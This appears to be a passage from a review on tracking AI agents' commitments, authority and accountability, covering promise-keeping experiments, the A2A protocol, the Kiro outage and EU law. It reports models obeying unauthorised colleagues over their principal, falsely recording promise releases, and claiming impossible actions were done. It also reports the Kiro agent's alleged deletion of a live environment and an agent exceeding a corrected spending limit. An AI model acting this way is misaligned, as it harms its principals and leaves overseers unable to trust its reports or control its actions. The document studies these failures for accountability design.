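| Qwen3.8 27B | 31 | 64 | 21 | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 58 | 24 | 21 | 49 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17 | 28 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(The first column is for runs without the policy. Managers count as the wrong party only in runs with it, because otherwise it is unclear whether a manager may cancel.)

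Llama dropped its promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them as when someone had, so most of these drops were lapses rather than responses to a cancellation. Qwen3.5 and Gemma tended to acknowledge a valid cancellation and then book the room a few messages later. The larger Qwen3.8 rarely did this, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when an ordinary colleague told it to. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83% of such runs, although it usually checked with Alice when the colleague only hinted that it should.

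Most models also let a third party reinstate a cancelled promise. When Alice cancelled a promise and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead after all, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least 67% of runs without the policy. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%.

Different kinds of information reduced different mistakes. Stating the policy greatly reduced wrongful releases by the larger models but did little to stop the smaller ones from acting after a valid release. Reminding the assistant at every step that it owed the promise to Alice made this second mistake more common in three of the four models most prone to it. Gemma's rate rose from 53% to 74%, probably because the reminder still described the commitment as open after Alice had cancelled it. Adding the commitment's current status cut the rate to 32%.

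Wei and colleagues then had five of the models keep their own ledger of promises. Without the policy, all of them except Llama almost stopped acting on released promises. But in 42% to 85% of the runs where someone without authority had spoken, the models wrongly recorded a release. An investigator who trusted such a ledger would conclude that the assistant owed Alice nothing. The ledger worked better with the policy. GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of episodes correctly with both, compared with 49% with the policy alone. The other four models improved by 4 to 10 points, which could be chance.

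The episodes were scripted, and only Alice answered questions, so the exact rates may not carry over to real offices. The results still support having software control, where possible, who can release an agent from a commitment. Nguyen and colleagues' mechanism checks who sent a message before changing a record, so a bystander's message cannot release anyone. That protection covers only messages in the mechanism's own format. If a colleague writes "don't bother with the room" in a chat, a model still has to interpret the remark.

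### From ordinary language to a record

Suppose the bank writes to the client: "Your card should arrive within a week of our receiving your form, unless we need more documents." To turn this sentence into a commitment record, a model must determine whether it is a promise, who made it, when the week begins, and what the exception covers. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately.

Tang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on recognising promises. They used GPT-6.1 Sol to find promises of later action in chatbot replies and compared its results with 400 human labels. When it found a promise in a reply, the annotators agreed 94% of the time, but it missed 31% of the replies in which they had found one. It did less well at marking the exact words of the promise, with an F1 score of 0.67. It sometimes mistook questions such as "What time tomorrow would you like me to remind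 you?" for promises.

Identifying the debtor can be harder in a group. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could tell who had taken on each task in simulated meetings. From the audio alone, a system built on OpenAI's models named the right person for 48.5% of tasks and one built on Google's for 6.9%. When the systems also had emails, slides and voice samples, the figures rose to 69.0% and 63.0%. Much of the difficulty may have been recognising voices, which agents that exchange signed messages don't need to do.

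Deadlines cause trouble when they depend on another event, as all three do in the credit-card case. *Time as Structure* (2026) reports a test on 41 contracts, in which a language model found ten links between dates that a program could use to calculate a deadline. Only three were correct when checked. The model nearly always got the length of time right, but it often counted from the wrong event or confused one party or object with another. All three correct links came from sentences that named the starting event explicitly. Ten links are too few to establish an error rate, but the type of error matters because a model that counted the courier's three days from the client's request instead of from the printing would wrongly find the courier six days late.

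Small words can also change what a debtor owes. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) proposes questions for checking obligations that a model has extracted from contracts, based on the mistakes models most often make. A checker should ask whether the model has changed "may" to "must", left out a condition that triggers the obligation, or dropped an exception. A model could easily make all three mistakes with the bank's sentence.

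Even a simple example can be ambiguous. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) proposes that language models translate remarks into commitments automatically. When a team leader tells a coding agent "I'll review the pull request in the next 24 hours", the proposed result is:

C(TeamLead, CodingAgent, PR_Submitted, Review_Within_24h)

The leader probably meant 24 hours from the time of speaking. In the record, the promise is conditional on the agent submitting the pull request (a proposed change to the code), and the 24 hours could be read as starting then. If the agent submits its work the next morning, the two readings give different deadlines.

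If a model got a commitment's debtor, creditor, antecedent and consequent each right 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, only 66% of its records would be entirely correct. Even a correct record may contain a promise that the agent cannot keep. Tang and colleagues asked four small open models to do things later but gave them no tools for acting later, and 46% of the replies promised something impossible or falsely reported it as done. GPT-6.1 Sol did this in 4% of its replies.

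Agents can avoid translation by stating their commitments in a formal language from the start. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of agents in the video game Minecraft. One agent uses a compact code to propose what it will do and what its partner should do next. If the two plans fit, software creates a pair of commitments. For example, the first agent commits to giving its partner some planks, and the partner commits to giving back a finished table once it has them. The software then checks in the game whether the planks and the table have arrived, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' mechanism relies on the agents' opinions about fulfilment. Small models trained to use the code completed as many tasks as those that communicated in free text, and took 68% less time to agree.

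Zhu and colleagues check separately whether the agents formed a commitment, whether they fulfilled it, and whether fulfilling it completed the original task. This lets them distinguish a broken commitment from one that was wrong for the task, as the courier's was in the credit-card case.

The method works in Minecraft because it involves only two agents, a fixed list of actions, and a world that software can inspect. The bank, the office and the courier could plausibly agree on a similar code for printing and delivering cards. The client would still write to the bank in ordinary language, so the bank's system would have to translate at least that promise. It could show the client the resulting record, including the date the seven days begin, and ask for confirmation before starting work.

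## From software agents to the people and companies behind them

A record that the client's card is due by day 8 must also show who owes it. If a language-model agent wrote the promise, the record could list either the agent or the bank as the debtor. Only the bank can refund a fee or pay compensation. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable, and that threats such as dismissal and legal liability do not apply to it. They want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions, the process it carries out and the guardrails that limit it.

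In Singh's account, one agent can let another speak for it. The record can therefore keep the bank as debtor and list the software separately:

C(bank, client, requested, delivered within 7 days), created by agent *a* on the bank's authority

The client then has a claim on the bank whichever agent the bank used, even if the bank has since replaced it. The agent's name still helps the bank's engineers find what to repair. But if the agent had no authority to make promises, the bank could reasonably deny having made one, so the client needs some way to check the agent's authority.

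### Proving whom an agent acts for

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says an outsider should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and that the agent has permission for the action. Many agents prevent this by impersonating their users, for example by operating a website through a browser as if they were the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends replacing impersonation with an access token, a digital pass that names both the user and the agent. If somebody cancelled the client's card request, the bank could then tell whether the client or the client's software had done it.

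*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates *ownership*, which links an agent to the human responsible for it, from *delegation*, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. Delegation here means lending authority, not replacing the debtor of a commitment. The owner issues a signed credential that only one agent can use. It expires at a set time, and the owner can revoke it sooner. If an agent's permission ended on day 5 and it hired a courier on day 6, it acted without authority, but the investigator would still know which person to ask.

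An agent that spends money needs limits too. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking each transaction against the same organisational record that governs human staff, with one limit per transaction and another for the total. It also describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which ties a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a particular transaction and returns a receipt. A courier could use such an authorisation to show that the bank had agreed to pay for express delivery of this card.

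Authority can change while an agent is working. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start of a negotiation that lasted several days, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller may already be shipping the goods, so the buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents recheck their authority before every privileged action, and that both sides confirm the terms before committing and have a cooling-off period afterwards.

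### Tracing across organisational boundaries

Reid and colleagues distinguish *causal attribution*, which identifies the agent that caused an outcome, from *principal attribution*, which identifies who authorised its action. Even inside one company, causal attribution can succeed while principal attribution fails, for example when several agents share an account or one agent serves many people without logging whom each task was for. Reid and colleagues consider this fixable with existing technology, and recommend a separate identity for every running copy of an agent, a named owner for each, and a ban on borrowed credentials.

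Tracing becomes harder as the organisations involved have fewer rules in common.

| Setting | Obstacle to tracing | Controls that Reid and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | The record is scattered across the agents or does not identify their principals | Logs of every action and hand-off; agent identities linked to owners; accountability assigned to roles in advance |
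| Several organisations share a set of rules | Each keeps its own log, and the logs do not join up | A shared identity system; a log that reveals tampering; signed records; agreed definitions; a procedure for disputes |
| Agents meet on the open internet | Nobody has the standing to issue identities to all of them | Voluntary identity standards; public registries; shared incident reports; treating unknown agents as untrusted |

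The credit-card case belongs in the middle row. If each company signed the record of its own agents' actions, the office's record might show that it handed over the card on day 7 while the courier's showed day 8. The signatures would stop either company from quietly changing its record later, but they would not reveal which date was correct, since a signature proves only that a company vouched for its record.

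Signed records can also mislead even when they match. Reid and colleagues warn that two organisations may attach different meanings to a field labelled "deadline". The bank could mean the day the card arrives, and the courier could mean the day it leaves the depot. A shared definition removes the ambiguity, and a dispute procedure gives the parties the context group that several of the formal models leave out.

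On the open internet, an agent can break a commitment and return under another name. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but nobody can force people to use identities for agents they run on their own computers. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. When an agent has no known principal, it may be impossible to find the debtor of its commitments.

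Better identities do not solve the problem of many hands, where so many agents contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Reid and colleagues would attribute such harm to the participating agents together. An organisation can still decide beforehand that a particular role, such as the system's owner, will answer for it.

### What Agent2Agent records

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets one agent give work to another, even if different companies built them. Google released it in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports support from more than 150 organisations. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the protocol's four basic objects: a card that describes an agent, a task, the messages about the task, and the artifacts the task produces. The protocol hides each agent's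 tools, memory and plans from the others.

| What an investigator wants to know | What A2A provides |
|---|---|
| Who did the work? | The agent's card, which may name the organisation behind it and may carry a signature |
| Who asked for it? | Credentials with each request, but no standard field for the person behind the requesting agent |
| What did they agree? | Messages, in free text or structured data |
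| When was it due? | No standard field |
| What happened? | The task's state and history, and any artifacts |
| Who permitted it? | A state meaning "authorisation required"; the permission itself normally travels outside the protocol |

A task's states resemble those of a commitment, but they describe progress, not obligation. A task can end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, but there is no state for "violated". If the bank and the courier had used A2A, both the courier's task for the bank and the bank's task for the client could have ended on day 10 as "completed", although the bank's was two days late.

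The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* leaves identity to standard web security. An agent must authenticate every request it receives, but each developer decides what an authenticated agent may do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) contrasts A2A's coarse permissions with methods that tie authority to individual operations. Ghumare explains in the second part of the guide that signing a card protects it from tampering, but the recipient must still decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it.

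Developers have already run into these gaps. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes a system at the data company Eon in which the right answer can depend on who asks. A2A had no standard place for the asker's identity, so the team put it inside the identifier that groups related tasks. This worked only because Eon controlled both ends of the connection. The team also wrote an extension to carry the sources behind an answer, because readers could not check the answer from its text alone.

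Errors from remote agents could also disappear, because they sometimes arrived without any text and the surrounding software could drop them. The requesting agent then answered from whatever information it already had. An investigator who read only that agent's context would see an invented answer and no sign of the failure. Schifter would still choose A2A again, because it let the team connect agents that others had built.

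A2A does let an agent that needs approval pause its task and ask the agent that sent the task, which can pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person. Pausing does not itself grant permission, and approval for one interruption does not cover later messages. The specification recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that needs them, so that the others in the chain cannot read them. This improves security, but an investigator will then need records from outside A2A to find out who approved what.

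Companies could use the protocol's extensions to add the missing fields, including the debtor, the deadline and the proof of authority. They would first have to agree on what those fields mean, and Schifter notes that there is no public registry where they could look this up.

### The Kiro incident

In December 2025, an interruption hit AWS Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) use to track their spending. It affected one region, in mainland China. Amazon and the press have since disagreed about whether an AI agent or a person was at fault.

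The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* (February 2026). Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people running them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required.

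Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a misconfigured access role, and that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also said the event was small and had prompted no customer inquiries. It later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

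The newspaper's sources also described an earlier outage involving another of Amazon's AI tools. Amazon denied that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

Both sides have reasons to favour their own account. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, while the Financial Times relied on unnamed employees. But much of the disagreement about the December incident is over which cause to call the error. If the sources are right, the outage required both a role that allowed the deletion and a decision to delete. A narrower role would have blocked Kiro, and a less drastic repair would presumably have kept the service running. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, each cause has degree of responsibility 1.

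Amazon's point about manual actions is a good reason to fix the role, which was dangerous whoever used it. But it does not show that an engineer *would* have deleted the environment. Amazon's statement includes neither replays of Kiro's session, which could show how often Kiro makes that choice, nor records of similar repairs, which could show how often engineers do.

A formal model would have needed the following records.

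| Record | Needed for the December incident | Publicly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Who ran Kiro, who configured the access role, and who had to review changes | An engineer was involved; the others are unidentified |
| Permissions | What the role was meant to allow, what it did allow, and whether Kiro had an identity of its own | The engineer's permissions were too broad; employees say Kiro shared them |
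| Commitments | Who owed a review before the change, and what AWS owed its customers | A second approval was normal practice, according to employees |
| Authority | What the engineer told Kiro to do, and whether Kiro asked before deleting anything | Kiro asks by default; nobody has said whether it did so here |

With these records, an investigator could work out who had broken an explicit rule, but might not be able to settle whether deleting a live environment was acceptable, because a permission defines what an agent is able to do, not what a competent agent would do. It is also unclear whether the second approval was compulsory before December. If it was only customary, it was at most an implicit commitment in Singh's sense. Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and no model of a single run could show whether this made anyone less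 careful.

The dispute changes little for customers, who would complain to Amazon on either account because it employed the engineer, controlled the access role and built Kiro. If another company had been running Kiro, the fault would have been that company's under "user error" and Amazon's under "AI error".

### Shifting the blame

Formal attribution could help companies escape blame. A company could present a diagnosis such as "web-browsing agent, step 12" as a complete explanation of a failure, even though somebody chose the agent, gave it its permissions and decided how much to check its work.

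Blame can also fall on the person closest to a failure, even if they had little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A log may show who clicked "approve" but not who assigned that person hundreds of requests to review. Reid and colleagues describe how overloaded reviewers come to trust automated outputs too readily and approve requests by reflex. A model in which the reviewer owes a careful check would count each of these approvals as a violation by the reviewer.

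The company usually also writes the model, so it could assign every risky duty to a contractor or a junior employee, and the software would apply those assignments as written.

Defenders of formal models can reply that explicit records make all this harder. If the client holds a record that names the bank as debtor, the bank cannot name its software instead once the card is late. A record of permissions lets an investigator trace a failure beyond the engineer to whoever set up the role. A specification can also show that a junior employee has a duty without the authority to carry it out. To protect reviewers, Reid and colleagues recommend tracking how many approvals each reviewer handles and how long each approval takes, and giving reviewers the power to stop an agent or reverse its actions.

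The reply is convincing for records of duties and permissions, but not for a bare label that names an agent and a step. It also holds only if the company cannot rewrite the records on its own. Fortune (2026) reported in March on an internal Amazon document about a later series of outages. The document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but according to CNBC, someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon maintains that only one of those incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was unrelated to AI, so the edit may have corrected a mistake. An outsider could judge whether it did from a log that kept both versions and the reason for the change.

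### What the law adds

A court can sometimes decide who must pay without tracing the fault inside a company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, and the passenger did not have to show which part of the airline's system had gone wrong.

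The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with records. Its rules for high-risk systems distinguish providers, which develop the systems, from deployers, which use them. Once those rules apply, providers must build in automatic logging, and both must retain any logs they control for at least six months. Deployers must also give the people who oversee a system the necessary training and authority, which gives those people some protection against becoming a crumple zone.

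These duties would cover only part of the credit-card case. Software that assesses a person's creditworthiness generally counts as high-risk, so the Act would require a log of the system's operation if the bank spent its three days on an automated credit check. An agent that forwards requests to a printing office probably does not count as high-risk, so the Act might not require any log if the request sat unread in that agent's queue.
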